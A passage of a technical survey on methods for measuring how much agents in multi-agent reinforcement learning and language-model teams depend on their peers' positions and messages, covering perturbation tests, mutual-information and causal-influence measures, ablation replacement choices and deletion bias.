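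These findings seem to conflict with the earlier one that predators trained by the same method hardly influenced each other, but both could be right. A predator's network may be sensitive to its teammates' positions while the prey's movements still explain nearly everything the predator does, so that the teammates have little visible effect on its path. The altered inputs might also have been so unrealistic that they caused reactions that never occur in normal play. Or the teams may have differed. Sharma and colleagues note that teams trained separately under identical conditions can behave quite differently, so a claim about MADDPG in general would need profiles from many trained teams. Even for a single team, error bars should be calculated with each episode, not each time step, as one observation, because successive time steps are so similar.

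Zaroukian and colleagues say that a changed action would imply that the receiver is coordinating its movements with its teammate, but a predator that swerves only to avoid bumping into its teammate would also respond. The direction of the response and the distance between the predators could help distinguish the two behaviours. If the predators divide the field between them, a predator whose input puts its teammate further left should shift right to cover the gap, even when the two are far apart. A predator that only avoids collisions should react only at close range. Percentages averaged over all time steps discard both the direction and the distance.

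A more obvious way to test whether agents react to each other is to replace some of them. Sharma and colleagues replaced a trained prey's pursuers with Chasers and with "Interceptors", which head for the nearest point where they can cut the prey off. The prey then circled at an average distance of 0.50 to 0.55 from the centre, much closer in than before. Its behaviour clearly depended on its pursuers, but the experiment can't show which pursuer it was reacting to, or when, because the swap changed the whole course of the game. Displacing one teammate in one recorded input is a narrower test, but the cause of any response is certain.

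The prey had not moved in tight circles when its original pursuers chased it. A trained policy can evidently contain behaviour that appears only in unfamiliar conditions, which is a reason to be careful when interpreting a predator's response to a large displacement.

Both studies displaced teammates one at a time, so they do not show how a predator would react if several were displaced at once. Zaroukian and colleagues also left for future work the question of how their measure relates to other measures of coordination. *Does Centralized Learning Help Embodied Agents Coordinate* (2026) uses several measures that such a comparison could include. For a pair of predators, it measures how often they pursue different prey, catch prey together or stand on opposite sides of it, and how much one predator's move reveals about the other's in the same situation. It doesn't treat any one of these measures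 as proof of coordination. Comparing them with state-space perturbation could be informative where the results disagree. For example, predators that respond strongly to each other but never surround their prey may only be avoiding each other.

*Responsible Emergent Multi-Agent Behavior* (2023) adapts instantaneous coordination from messages to positions and calls the resulting score "position-based social influence". Pursuers trained with the paper's own method averaged up to 0.375 bits per time step, compared with at most 0.15 for pursuers trained with other methods. A shared prey can inflate this score too, so displacing teammates in the same pursuers' inputs would show how much of the difference is due to dependence.

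### Agents with memory

The procedure assumes that an agent's action depends only on its current input. Many agents have a memory, usually a *hidden state*, which is a list of numbers that the network updates at each time step and uses in its next decision. Such an agent can act differently when it receives the same input again.

To measure the one-step response of an agent with memory, the experimenter has to hold its hidden state fixed along with the rest of its input. Otherwise, part of the difference in its response could come from earlier events. *Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* does this when it calculates how a second agent's action would have changed if the first had acted differently, given the second agent's actual view and hidden state.

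If the receiver has memory, displacing a teammate for one time step is a different test from displacing it for many. For example, a receiver might steer by its teammate's average position over the last ten time steps. Displacing the teammate by 0.3 for one step shifts that average by only 0.03, so the receiver barely reacts and seems almost independent of its teammate. Displacing it for all ten steps shifts the average by the full 0.3.

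A brief displacement can also exaggerate how much the receiver depends on its teammate's position. A receiver might estimate its teammate's velocity by comparing the last two positions. If the teammate suddenly appears 0.3 further to the right, the estimated velocity jumps and the receiver may react strongly. If the displacement continues, the estimate returns to normal at the next step and the reaction may disappear. A sustained displacement is therefore better for testing whether the receiver depends on its teammate's position, while a brief one is useful for testing how it handles a sudden jump or a faulty reading.

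An experimenter could run either test without noticing the choice. Suppose they feed a recorded run to a network with memory and displace the teammate at every step. If the program restores the recorded hidden state before each step, every result is a response to a single displacement. If the hidden state carries over, the effects of the displacements accumulate in memory, making the test a sustained one. Both procedures produce percentages for the same kind of coordination profile, so the experimenter has to report which one they used.

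A brief change can also affect an agent long after the input returns to normal. *Investigating Memory in Model-Free RL with POPGym Arcade* (2025) tested single agents with memory on balancing a pole on a moving cart. Corrupted observations could still alter an agent's choice of action 50 and 100 time steps later, and similar effects appeared with several training algorithms and types of memory. If a teammate's position has a similarly lasting effect, measuring only the next action will underestimate the receiver's dependence. Plotting the response against the time since the change is better.

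How long to wait between displacements depends on the task. *Unraveling the Hidden Dynamical Structure in Recurrent Neural Policies* (2026) added random noise to agents' hidden states at one moment and left their observations unchanged. In two video games that demand constant reactions to enemies or other fish, the hidden states sometimes took a long time to settle. An experimenter who displaces a teammate again before the receiver's hidden state has settled will measure a mixture of the responses to both displacements, unless they first reset the hidden state to its recorded value.

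The longer a sustained test on recorded data lasts, the less the recorded inputs match what the receiver would have done. If the receiver would have turned left at the first displaced step, it would have been somewhere else by the tenth, but the recording still gives its original position and velocity. The alternative is to let the simulation continue with the teammate displaced in the receiver's input throughout. The inputs then follow from the receiver's own actions, but the prey and the real teammates also react to those actions, so the receiver's later behaviour is partly a response to their reactions.

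## Changing the messages an agent receives

A teammate's position is awkward to alter, because it has to stay inside the arena and there are endlessly many places to put it. Messages are easier. Many agents have a separate channel on which they send one symbol from a short list at each time step. In the simplest version, which researchers call *cheap talk*, sending a symbol costs nothing and does nothing except reach the other agents. An experimenter can give the receiver every possible message in the same situation and see what it would do after each one. (Nobody can do that with free text, so language models need different tests.)

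### From a table of counts to bits

Most measures of communication start from *mutual information*, the amount by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. Suppose a peer, usually called the speaker in this research, sends X or Y, and the receiver then turns left or right. Over 100 rounds, the counts are:

| | Receiver turns left | Receiver turns right |
|---|---|---|
| Speaker sends X | 40 | 10 |
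| Speaker sends Y | 10 | 40 |

The mutual information between the message M and the action A is

I(M; A) = Σ p(m, a) log₂ [p(m, a) / (p(m) p(a))].

Here p(m, a) is the share of rounds with message m and action a, p(m) and p(a) are the overall shares of that message and that action, and the sum runs over all four cells. If message and action were unrelated, every cell would hold 25 rounds. Each cell with 40 rounds adds 0.4 × log₂(0.4/0.25), or about 0.271, and each cell with 10 subtracts about 0.132, for a total of 0.278 bits. If two opposite cells held 50 rounds each and the others held none, the total would be one bit.

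Two common measures apply this formula to different actions:

speaker consistency = I(speaker's message; speaker's own next action)

instantaneous coordination = I(speaker's message; receiver's next action)

Speaker consistency measures positive signalling without involving the receiver. Instantaneous coordination includes the receiver, but it is a correlation, so agents responding to the same prey can inflate it.

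Li, Zhou and colleagues (2021) had the same difficulty with a different method in *Learning Emergent Discrete Message Communication for Cooperative Reinforcement Learning*. They trained a classifier to predict each predator's action from the messages it had received, and used the classifier's accuracy to measure positive listening. But that accuracy can be high even if the receiver ignores the messages, because all the predators may be looking at the same prey.

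### The causal influence of communication

Lowe and colleagues proposed a measure that changes the message instead, the *causal influence of communication*, or CIC. It works as follows:

1. Set up a test game and note what each agent observes.
2. Read off from the speaker's policy how likely it is to send each possible message in this game.
3. Give the receiver each message in turn, with the rest of its input unchanged, and read off the probabilities of its actions.
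4. Average those probabilities, weighting each message by how likely the speaker is to send it. The result is how the receiver would act, on average, over the messages it might get.
5. Compute the mutual information between message and action from these probabilities.
6. Repeat for many games and average the results.

For a single game, the calculation in step 5 is

Σₘ p(m) Σₐ π(a | o, m) log₂ [π(a | o, m) / p̄(a)],

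where p(m) comes from step 2, π(a | o, m) from step 3 and p̄(a) from step 4. The receiver's other inputs, o, are the same throughout.

Instantaneous coordination pools all the games and then computes mutual information once, whereas CIC computes it within each game and then averages. Lowe and colleagues use an imaginary game to show why the order matters. The speaker picks one of two actions, A or B, at random and truthfully announces it. The receiver then chooses whichever of its own two actions pays better against the announced one. The payoffs change every round. In one round, the receiver might earn 3 for left and 1 for right against A, but 0 for left and 2 for right against B, so it should go left after A and right after B. With independent random payoffs, four kinds of round are equally common:

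| Best reply to A | Best reply to B | Influence of the message |
|---|---|---|
| Left | Right | 1 bit |
| Right | Left | 1 bit |
| Left | Left | 0 bits |
| Right | Right | 0 bits |

In 400 rounds, with 100 of each kind and the speaker announcing A in half of each, the receiver chooses left 100 times and right 100 times after hearing A, and does the same after hearing B. Message and action look unrelated, so instantaneous coordination is zero. CIC is 0.5 bits, because the message fully determines the receiver's action in half the rounds and makes no difference in the others. Comparing recorded rounds with identical payoffs would also give 0.5 bits, but payoffs drawn from a continuous range almost never repeat.

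This version of CIC covers only the receiver's next action, but a message may take longer to have an effect. Eccles, Bachrach and colleagues (2019), in *Biases for Emergent Communication in Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning*, extended it to all the messages a receiver has had so far. They compare the receiver's action probabilities with those the same network produces when it gets the same observations but every message is replaced with zeros. They also train the network so that its output with zeroed messages matches its usual behaviour as closely as possible without the messages. Zeros then represent an unknown message rather than an input the network was never trained on.

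Influence can also change during training. *Mastering emergent language* (2019) measured CIC between a trained guide and a new learner in a simulated world. The guide's messages strongly affected the learner's actions early on, but the effect faded as the learner grew more confident. Messages may therefore have mattered earlier in training even if the score is low at the end.

### Speakers that seldom vary their message

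CIC weights each message by how likely the speaker is to send it. CIC is therefore zero if the speaker always sends the same message in a given situation, even if the receiver would react strongly to a different one.

Suppose a treasure lies to the left or the right with equal probability. A guide sees it and always announces the correct side, and a receiver that can't see it goes where the guide says. The receiver depends on the guide completely, but CIC is zero because the guide would send only one message in any given game, which leaves no other message to compare it with. If the receiver instead sees the treasure and ignores the guide, CIC is still zero. Instantaneous coordination is one bit in both cases, so neither measure can distinguish total dependence from none.

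*Miss Tools and Mr Fruit* (Bouchacourt and Baroni, 2019) describes a milder version of the problem, in which one agent almost always says "u" and the other repeats whatever it hears. If the first agent says "v" 1% of the time, mutual information is only 0.08 bits. The paper's remedy, called *message effect*, is to draw the replacement messages with equal probability, regardless of what the speaker would normally say. The second agent then hears "v" half the time, and the first agent's influence is obvious.

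The table compares the measures for all four examples. The last column is the mutual information when every message is equally likely.

| Example | Instantaneous coordination | CIC | All messages equally likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random announcement, receiver picks the best reply | 0 bits | 0.5 bits | 0.5 bits |
| Guide always correct, receiver can't see the treasure | 1 bit | 0 bits | 1 bit |
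| Guide always correct, receiver sees the treasure and ignores the guide | 1 bit | 0 bits | 0 bits |
| Speaker says "v" 1% of the time, receiver repeats it | 0.08 bits | 0.08 bits | 1 bit |

CIC is closer to measuring realized influence, meaning how much the speaker's messages affect what the receiver does on average. The last column measures responsiveness, meaning how the receiver would react to messages that the speaker could have sent. For example, a fire alarm that goes off once in ten years has little influence on what people in the building do on an average day, but they would all leave if it rang. Responsiveness is usually the better guide to what would happen if a peer broke down or started lying, but it can be misleading because a network may react strangely to a symbol it has hardly ever received.

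CIC can miss realized influence too, as in the guide example, because it holds both the speaker's and the receiver's views fixed. One solution is to hold only the receiver's view fixed and use the messages the guide would send across all the situations the receiver can't tell apart. The measured influence is then one bit when the receiver can't see the treasure and zero when it can.

Bouchacourt and Baroni measured message effect in pairs of agents that exchanged symbols from a vocabulary of ten. One agent saw a fruit, the other saw two tools, and they had to pick the better tool for the fruit. For agents without memory, communication raised the success rate from 85% to 97%. The fruit player's messages had an average effect of 5.0 on the tool player. For agents trained without communication, which received the same dummy message at every turn, replacing that message had an average effect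 of 0.13.

The contrast is convincing, but 5.0 is too high to take literally. If all ten messages are equally likely, including the one actually sent, the effect can't exceed the logarithm of ten, which is 2.3 with natural logarithms and 3.3 in bits. The dummy message that opens each game isn't subject to this limit, but the average effect of the starting player's messages, 3.9, also exceeds it. This is probably because the researchers drew ten replacements at random, with repeats allowed, which misses the original message about 35% of the time. Trying each of the ten symbols once would have taken no more computation and would always have included the original.

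### Agents that signal without listening

In Lowe and colleagues' experiment, each agent's messages predicted its own actions but hardly affected those of other agents. The researchers then found out why the agents sent such messages.

In each round, a randomly chosen agent sends a symbol, the other sees it and replies with a symbol, and then both act at once. The researchers tried games with two, four and eight actions per agent, and gave the agents four, six and ten symbols respectively. They trained the agents with REINFORCE, a basic algorithm that makes choices more likely when they bring more reward than expected.

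When the payoffs stayed the same in every round, the agents didn't learn to signal. In most games each agent settled on a single action, so there was nothing to announce. When the payoffs changed every round, speaker consistency rose to 0.19, 0.48 and 0.54 in the three sizes of game, compared with at most 0.016 for random messages.

The CIC figures are harder to interpret because they presumably include a constant. The formula's minimum should be zero, but the paper gives the lowest possible value for the smallest games as 1.386, which is the natural logarithm of 4, the number of symbols. The minimums for the larger games are the natural logarithms of 6 and 10. If so, the influence is the amount by which the average exceeds the minimum. The average for the smallest games was 1.408, so the influence, converted to bits, is about 0.03. It is about 0.007 bits in the middle games and practically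 nothing in the largest.

Even with an average influence of 0.03 bits, the message could have mattered in some games. At the smallest size, 10.7% of games were more than 2% above the minimum. If all the influence was in those games, it averaged about 0.3 bits there, which is substantial for an agent with only two actions. So "hardly listened" is right for most games but perhaps not all.

The speakers varied their messages a good deal. In the smallest games, the entropy of their messages averaged 1.12, compared with 1.39 for completely random messages. The low CIC therefore doesn't seem to be due to speakers always sending the same message, which would also have produced a low score.

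To find out where the signalling came from, the researchers changed the training in three ways. The table gives the resulting speaker consistency.

| Training | 2 actions | 4 actions | 8 actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.20 | 0.51 | 0.54 |
| Each agent receives random symbols instead of the ones sent | 0.20 | 0.49 | 0.60 |
| No training of the message output | 0.17 | 0.43 | 0.69 |
| Separate networks for messages and actions | 0.03 | 0.12 | 0.02 |

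Random symbols replaced the real messages, so the messages could not have helped any agent. The agents still "signalled" as much as before and earned about the same reward (1.42 against 1.43 in the smallest games).

Lowe and colleagues attribute the effect to each agent using one network to choose both its actions and its messages. The network's last shared layer has to represent situations differently when they call for different actions. The message output reads from the same layer, so its symbols tend to line up with the coming action even if that output is untrained. Using separate networks removed most of the effect. The paper describes it as disappearing completely, but 0.12 remains in the games with four actions.

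The researchers also trained small classifiers to predict an opponent's action with and without its message. Leaving out the message barely reduced accuracy, which is evidence that the messages were redundant.

The accidental signalling also appeared beyond one-off games, in agents that remembered the last five rounds and learned by a different algorithm. Using separate networks again removed it. Sharing layers between outputs is common, so accidental signalling could well happen elsewhere.

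### Rewarding agents for influence

*Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, by Natasha Jaques and colleagues, uses influence as a training goal. Each agent's reward is a weighted sum of what it earns in the game and how much it influences the others:

reward = α × game reward + β × influence

A message's influence on one receiver is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the receiver's action probabilities given that message and the receiver's average action probabilities over all the messages the speaker might have sent. The divergence measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are and is zero if they are identical. The speaker's total influence is the sum over all receivers.

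For a single receiver, CIC is the average of this quantity over the speaker's messages. In the example of the speaker that says "v" 1% of the time, a "v" has an influence of 6.6 bits and a "u" has 0.01, so the average over its messages is 0.08 bits. The reward is therefore higher for surprising messages. Over time, it also gives a speaker an incentive to vary what it sends, because the average is highest, at one bit, when "u" and "v" are equally common.

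Jaques and colleagues tested this on groups of five agents in two apple-collecting games. In *Cleanup*, apples grow only if some of the agents clean a river instead of harvesting. In *Harvest*, apples stop growing back if the agents pick them too fast. With the influence reward for their messages, the groups ended up collecting 166 in *Cleanup* and 951 in *Harvest*, compared with 89 and 485 for standard agents that had no message channel. Groups that had the channel but no influence reward also did worse for most of training. In *Cleanup*, the best setting trained the messages only on the influence reward.

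The researchers argue that a reward for influence can't make agents pester each other through messages, because the receiver learns its actions only from the game reward and can ignore messages that don't help. In support, they compared 100 training set-ups in each game and found that agents that were influenced more also earned more, with correlations of 0.67 in *Cleanup* and 0.34 in *Harvest*.

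The argument is plausible for a well-trained receiver, but it depends on training removing useless reactions, which doesn't always happen. The small language model, for example, did worse when it got messages about a different problem. The correlations support the argument only weakly, since a set-up that trains agents well could improve both their listening and their harvesting.

Influence through actions is an even worse guide to cooperation, as the researchers acknowledge. In a small test, one agent was trapped in a box and another could let it out. Agents trained with the influence reward opened the box in 88% of runs, and standard agents never did. But opening the box changes what the trapped agent can do, which has little to do with information. Shutting an agent in would presumably also count as influence.

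Once agents are trained to influence each other, a high influence score is no longer a sign that their communication is useful. It still means that receivers react to messages, but the training was meant to produce that reaction. The problem is worse when the reward goes to the receiver. To get communication started, Eccles and colleagues rewarded receivers for acting differently after different messages. They warn that most ways of making actions depend on messages harm performance, particularly before the speaker has learned to send sensible messages.

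*Multi-Agent Decision-Focused Learning via Value-Aware Sequential Communication* (2026) combines an influence term with training that favours messages that lead to better decisions. This may well produce more useful messages, but showing that it does requires comparing task results with the messages intact and with them changed.

### Setting every message to zero

One simple way to get such evidence is to silence the channel after training and see whether the team does worse. Hill, Koh and Jishnuanandh (2025), in *Communicating Plans, Not Percepts*, did this with two agents on a grid of six by six squares. The agents succeed when they stand on two different goal squares. At each step, each of them sends the other a 0 or a 1, and they have to work out for themselves what the symbols mean. After training, the researchers replaced every message with 0:

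| What the agents can see | Success with real messages | Success with every message set to 0 |
|---|---|---|
| The whole grid | 89.4% | 88.6% |
| Only nearby squares | 31.89% | 30.26% |

The paper concludes that the first result "confirms the messages are actively used", and that messages matter more when the agents see less.

The differences are small, and the paper doesn't report how many test episodes or training runs they come from, or give error bars. With 1,000 independent episodes per condition, the 95% margin of error would be about 2.7 percentage points on the first difference and 4.1 on the second, so both could easily be chance. The actual number of episodes may have been larger, because figures such as 31.89% can't come from exactly 1,000. The first difference would need nearly 12,000 episodes per condition to exceed its margin of error, and the second about 6,200. Showing that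 the second is larger than the first would take about 35,000. Starting both conditions from the same positions could reduce the number of episodes needed. However, more episodes with the same trained pair wouldn't show what another pair would have learned.

The paper's other evidence is a table of how often each action follows each message. When the whole grid was visible, agent 1 moved up 13.5% of the time after a 0 and 4.5% after a 1. But if the two messages were equally common, the mutual information between message and action was only about 0.025 bits for agent 1 and less than 0.01 bits for agent 2. Like instantaneous coordination, the table pools all situations. Both agents could see the goals, so the goals' positions may have affected both the message and the move. Pooling could also hide much stronger effects that cancel out.

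The researchers also trained a pair of agents with no channel. On a larger, ten-by-ten grid with a limited view, that pair succeeded in 0.0% of episodes, while a pair that could send messages succeeded in 30.8%. This difference is weak evidence of how much the second pair needed its messages, because the two pairs learned different policies and the first pair's training seems to have gone wrong. By a rough calculation, even agents moving at random would succeed in about 3% of episodes on that grid.

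These results are compatible with the agents making no use of their messages, a little use, or a good deal of use that rarely affected success. The test could have missed some dependence because 0 is one of the two normal messages. If a speaker sent 0 half the time, setting every message to 0 left half of them unchanged. An agent might also have reacted to a changed message but still reached its goal by a slightly different route.

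A one-step test would have needed less computation and given a clearer result. The researchers could have taken recorded situations, switched the incoming message from 0 to 1 or from 1 to 0, and compared the probabilities of the five possible moves. The network outputs these probabilities exactly, so randomness in individual episodes would not have added noise to the comparison.

*Auditability Is Not One Property* (2026) reports a test of this kind in a game designed so that the receiver can learn a private target only from the speaker. Replacing the message while holding the situation fixed changed the probability of the receiver's action by 0.998 on average. The receiver chose correctly 99.9% of the time with the true message, 50.3% with a shuffled one and 50.0% with none, over six training runs of 100,000 decisions each. An earlier version of the game gave only a negative result. Hill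 and colleagues also made success impossible without communication, by letting each agent see only its teammate's goal, but their agents never learned to solve the task.

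## Choosing the replacement, the comparison and the controls

Hill and colleagues set every message to 0, but there are other ways to change a signal. Every test of dependence requires choosing what to replace the peer's signal with, which output to compare, and how to tell a response from noise. Researchers who study the inner workings of neural networks make the same choices when they replace the output of one part of a network to find out what that part does. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026), a study of this kind on an image-recognition network, notes that the result can depend on the replacement value, the measure of change and the reference data, and that researchers often leave these choices unstated.

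### Five kinds of replacement

| Replacement | Question it answers | What else it changes |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (deletion) | What would the receiver do without this peer's signal? | Length, format, sometimes the instructions, and whether a peer seems to be there at all |
| A constant, such as zero or the average signal | Does the receiver need anything that varies in the signal? | The receiver may never have met the constant before |
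| Random noise | How does the receiver cope with a faulty signal? | The input may become unrealistic |
| A real signal from another episode | Does the receiver use what is specific to this situation? | The signal may contradict the rest of the input |
| A plausible false signal | Can this peer mislead the receiver? | Wording and length depend on whoever writes it |

A network with a fixed number of inputs needs a number in each one, so deleting a teammate's position means replacing it with a constant, usually zero. A language model's prompt can leave out the peer responses entirely, but other text often changes too. In *Group Perspective Matters* (2026), which studies debates between language models, the prompt with peer responses tells the model to derive the key steps again and then consider only objections that identify a specific error. The prompt without them tells it to find its least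 certain step and rework that one. This may be sensible in a working system, but in a test of dependence, any difference between the outputs could come from the instructions rather than the peer responses.

Extra text can have an effect even when the instructions stay the same. In *The Cost of Consensus*, Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026) had teams of ten copies of a small language model answer arithmetic problems with unusually large numbers, revise their answers twice and vote. During the revisions, the copies received no peer text, their peers' reasoning about the problem, or peers' reasoning about unrelated problems. The table gives the accuracy of the vote.

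| Model | No peer text | Unrelated reasoning | Real peer reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 61.0% | 63.2% | 58.8% |
| Ministral-3-8B | 48.3% | 31.3% | 20.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 41.0% | 40.3% | 39.3% |

Ministral lost 27.6 percentage points when it read its peers' reasoning, but it still lost 17 when it read unrelated reasoning instead. If the researchers had only deleted the peer text, they would have attributed the whole loss to what the peers wrote about the problem. Unrelated reasoning isn't neutral either. The researchers suggest that Qwen may have picked up useful arithmetic from it. They also didn't match the prompt lengths exactly. Qwen's prompts came to about 11,100 tokens (words or pieces of words) per problem with unrelated reasoning and 15,800 with real reasoning.

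False signals raise the same difficulty. Hao and colleagues gave language models one peer's wrong answer, either alone or with an assertion that it was correct, generic text that didn't solve the problem, or plausible but wrong reasoning. They chose 500 cases in which GPT-4o seemed easy to mislead, so the rates below are much higher than in ordinary debate.

| Form of the wrong answer | GPT-4o adopts it | DeepSeek-V4-Flash adopts it | Qwen3-Plus adopts it |
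|---|---|---|---|
| Answer alone | 64.4% | 20.0% | 23.4% |
| With an assertion | 64.8% | 23.8% | 37.8% |
| With generic text | 78.2% | 11.8% | 36.4% |
| With plausible wrong reasoning | 87.0% | 37.2% | 54.4% |

Compared with a bare assertion, generic text made GPT-4o more likely to adopt the wrong answer and DeepSeek less likely. A tester who used only one of these forms could rank models by their response to that form and mistake the result for a general ranking. All three models moved in the same direction when reasoning replaced the generic text, but the reasoning was also about 100 tokens longer, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the argument's quality.

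A replacement should also carry the same label as the original message, because the label itself can affect whether the receiver adopts the answer. When Batra and colleagues relabelled a peer's response as the receiver's own earlier response, without changing its text, three models became more inclined to adopt its answer. In a choice between two answers, the shift would raise a 50% chance of adoption to between 68% and 79%.

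### Inputs the receiver has never met

In the chase, setting a teammate's relative position to zero puts the teammate on top of the predator. This position passes a filter that rejects places outside the arena, but it would almost never occur in play, so training has done little to shape the network's response to it. The predator might swerve hard even if it ignores its teammates at every distance that normally occurs, so the swerve would not show how much it depends on them in normal use.

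*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) points out that there is no reason to expect zero to be a neutral value for a network. The average signal can be a problem too, because a peer may never send it. For example, if a peer sends one of two symbols, coded as (1, 0) and (0, 1), their average is (0.5, 0.5), which is neither symbol.

*Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) distinguishes two effects of a replacement. *Deletion* removes information the network was using. *Spoofing* inserts information, which can make the network treat the situation as a different one or push it into a state it never reached in training. To reduce spoofing, Li and Janson search for the constant that disturbs the network's output least. All replacements that contain no information about the current input delete the same information, so any damage one of them does beyond that of the best constant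 must come from spoofing.

They tested this on components of GPT-2-small, an early language model, as it completed sentences with the right person's name. For the median component, replacing the output with the least damaging constant did 11.1% as much damage as replacing it with zero, 33.0% as much as using the average value and 17.7% as much as using a value from another sentence. Most of the damage in the usual tests therefore came from the replacement values themselves. These components were all parts of one network, and the proportions could be quite different for signals between agents.

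Spoofing can be a valid way to test dependence. If a predator receives a false but ordinary position for its teammate and moves to cover the gap, it has been misled because it relies on its teammate. Spoofing gives misleading results when it puts the receiver in a state it would never normally reach.

The best constant is easy to find when the channel has few symbols. For a channel that carries 0 or 1, the tester can set every message to 0, then every message to 1, and take the smaller loss. But that loss measures how much the receiver needs the information on average, so it can hide a strong reaction to a rare message such as a fire alarm.

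Another remedy is to train agents with some messages missing, so that missing messages are familiar during the test. *Message-Dropout* (2019) randomly sets each peer's messages to zero during training, so an agent with two peers learns to act with both messages, either one, or none. This only helps if the tester controls the training, and it may well reduce the dependence the tester wants to measure.

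For an agent that someone else has trained, the safest replacement to try first is usually a real signal from another episode. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) recommends such values, or averages, over zeros and noise because they keep a network closer to its usual range. However, these replacements remove only the information that varies between examples. If a teammate always hunts on the left side of the field, swapping its position between episodes leaves it on the left, so a receiver that relies on this habit may not respond to the swap.

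Real signals can also form impossible combinations with the rest of the input. It helps to take the replacement from an episode where the receiver was in a similar situation, and to report how the response changes as the match gets worse. A response that appears only with poor matches is probably a reaction to the mismatch.

### How far deletion shifts a team's inputs

*The Trace Is the State* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2026) works out how much deletion can distort results in teams of language models. It studies credit assignment, or estimating how much each message contributed to the team's final reward. One existing method deletes an agent's message and measures how much the reward falls.

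Suppose a planner writes a plan and a solver reads it word for word. Left to itself, the planner sends an empty message in 2% of runs. The solver's input then contains a plan 98% of the time when the planner is at work, and never when the tester deletes its message. *Total variation distance* measures how far apart two such sets of inputs are. It is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any event, so it is 0 if they are identical and 1 if they have nothing in common. Here the event "the input contains a plan" has probabilities of 0.98 and 0, so the distance is at least 0.98. In general, the paper's Proposition 1 gives

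shift ≥ 1 − probability that the agent would itself send the empty message.

The second half of the proposition limits the effect on the reward:

|bias| ≤ (highest expected reward − lowest expected reward) × shift,

where the highest and lowest are taken over all the inputs the solver might receive. If its chance of success ranges from 0.5 to 0.8, a shift of 0.98 can change the average by at most 0.3 × 0.98, or about 0.29. More runs would measure this change more precisely but would not shrink it.

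So the shift has a minimum but the bias has only a maximum, because the solver may receive inputs it would almost never see in normal use and still succeed just as often. Bias also depends on what the tester wants to know. Deletion measures the value of having the planner at all, but it is a biased measure of whether this plan was better than another plan the same agent might have written.

Chen and colleagues measured the bias on 150 mathematics problems with a planner, a solver and a checker. On the 52 problems where the choice of plan clearly mattered, deleting the plan raised the success rate in some cases and lowered it in others. The average size of these changes was 0.20, but they mostly cancelled out, leaving an average drop of only 0.02. Chance could account for much of the 0.20, because the figures with a plan come from only 16 runs per problem. If a team succeeds half the time,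 two averages of 16 runs typically differ by about 0.14. Using a fixed placeholder message instead of an empty one made no detectable difference.

Their own method avoids the shift by using messages that the agent could really have sent:

1. Record everything that affects the run, and restore the state just before the message.
2. Draw several alternative messages from the same agent, given the same context.
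3. Insert each one and let the rest of the team finish the task, several times per message.
4. Compare each message's average reward with the average for the other messages.

In a two-agent team, with four continuations per message, the method's ranking of the messages had a correlation of 0.69 with a reference ranking based on 16 continuations. Two such reference rankings had a correlation of 0.73 with each other. A network trained to predict the rewards from the same data reached a correlation of only 0.29 with the reference.

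Apart from sampling error, the method is exact only if the record is complete. The record must include tool results, stored memories and decisions about who acts next, unless the tester can resample the missing parts from the correct probability distribution. For example, restoring the text doesn't undo an agent's changes to a live website.

To measure dependence instead of credit, the tester can stop after the receiver's next output and compare that output across the alternative messages. Like the causal influence of communication, this version misses a receiver's reliance on a peer that always sends the same message in a given situation. To find out how the receiver would react to a mistake, the tester has to write a message that contains one.

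### Probabilities, actions or rewards

The receiver's action probabilities are the most sensitive measure to compare. Recording only the chosen action can hide or exaggerate a response. If a changed signal moves the probabilities of left and right from 95% and 5% to 55% and 45%, left is still the most likely action, and a tester who records only that will miss the change. If the signal moves them from 51% and 49% to 49% and 51%, the most likely action changes although the receiver has hardly reacted. When a language-model service doesn't provide its probabilities, the tester has to estimate them by running the same prompt many times.

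The *return*, or total reward, is further from the receiver's decision. Chen and colleagues point out that the return can carry no more information about a peer's message than the receiver's answer does, and the answer can carry no more than the receiver's full response. A reward that records only right or wrong stays the same when the receiver switches from one wrong answer to another.

Pieroth, Fitch and Belzner (2024), in *Detecting Influence Structures in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, developed return-based measures for tasks that go on indefinitely, such as managing an energy network. In such tasks the total reward may grow without limit, so they use the long-run average reward per step. They write Qⱼ(s, a) for how much agent j can expect to earn above or below its own average, in total, if the agents take the joint action a in state s and then follow their usual policies. Agent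 i's impact on agent j at that moment is

U = max Qⱼ − min Qⱼ,

where agent i tries each of its possible actions and everyone else's current action stays the same. Suppose agent i could move left, stay put or take agent j's coin, and agent j's values would be 0.5, 0.3 and −1.5. The impact is then 2.0. The *state impact* averages U over the actions the agents usually take in one state. The *total impact* also averages over states, according to how often they occur. If the impact is 2.0 in a tenth of the time steps and zero otherwise, the total impact is 0.2.

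These are examples of what the paper calls state and total influence measurement functions. Such a function can use any scale, but it must be positive when agent i's action can change agent j's expected return and zero otherwise.

The researchers tried the measures on three agents collecting coins on a grid. Agent 1 could make either of the others lose 2 points by taking that agent's coin, and agent 2 could do the same to agent 3. The estimates largely matched this arrangement, with agent 1 having a large impact on all the agents and agent 3 mainly on itself. But agent 3 loses the points even if it never observes the other agents. The measure therefore shows whose actions affect whose rewards, and a high value isn't evidence that an agent uses input from the others.

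Estimation errors can also make the estimated impact positive when the true impact is zero. If two actions are worth the same but the learned values are 0.1 too high for one and 0.1 too low for the other, the estimated impact is 0.2. Pieroth and colleagues prove that the error in the estimated impact is at most twice the largest error in the learned values.

A large one-step response can have no effect on the outcome. A predator might go round the left of an obstacle instead of the right and catch the prey just as soon, or its teammates might make up for its mistake. The effect may also fade along a long chain of agents. Chen and colleagues ranked the first agent's alternative messages separately in two halves of their data. The correlation between the rankings was 0.64 with two agents and 0.01 with ten, mostly because the choice of first message made little difference by the end of the longer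 chain.

Conversely, a small one-step response can have a large effect on the outcome if it repeats. Suppose a changed signal raises the probability of a fatal move by one percentage point per step, from 0.1% to 1.1%. Over 100 steps, the chance of at least one fatal move rises from about 10% to 67%. A receiver with memory may even show no immediate response if it stores a message and acts on it later. The one-step response and the outcome effect are therefore worth reporting separately.

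### How much the output varies on its own

A small network such as a predator's policy normally gives the same output whenever it receives the same input, but language models often give different outputs, even on settings that should remove randomness. The *noise floor* is how often, or how much, the output changes when the input stays the same.

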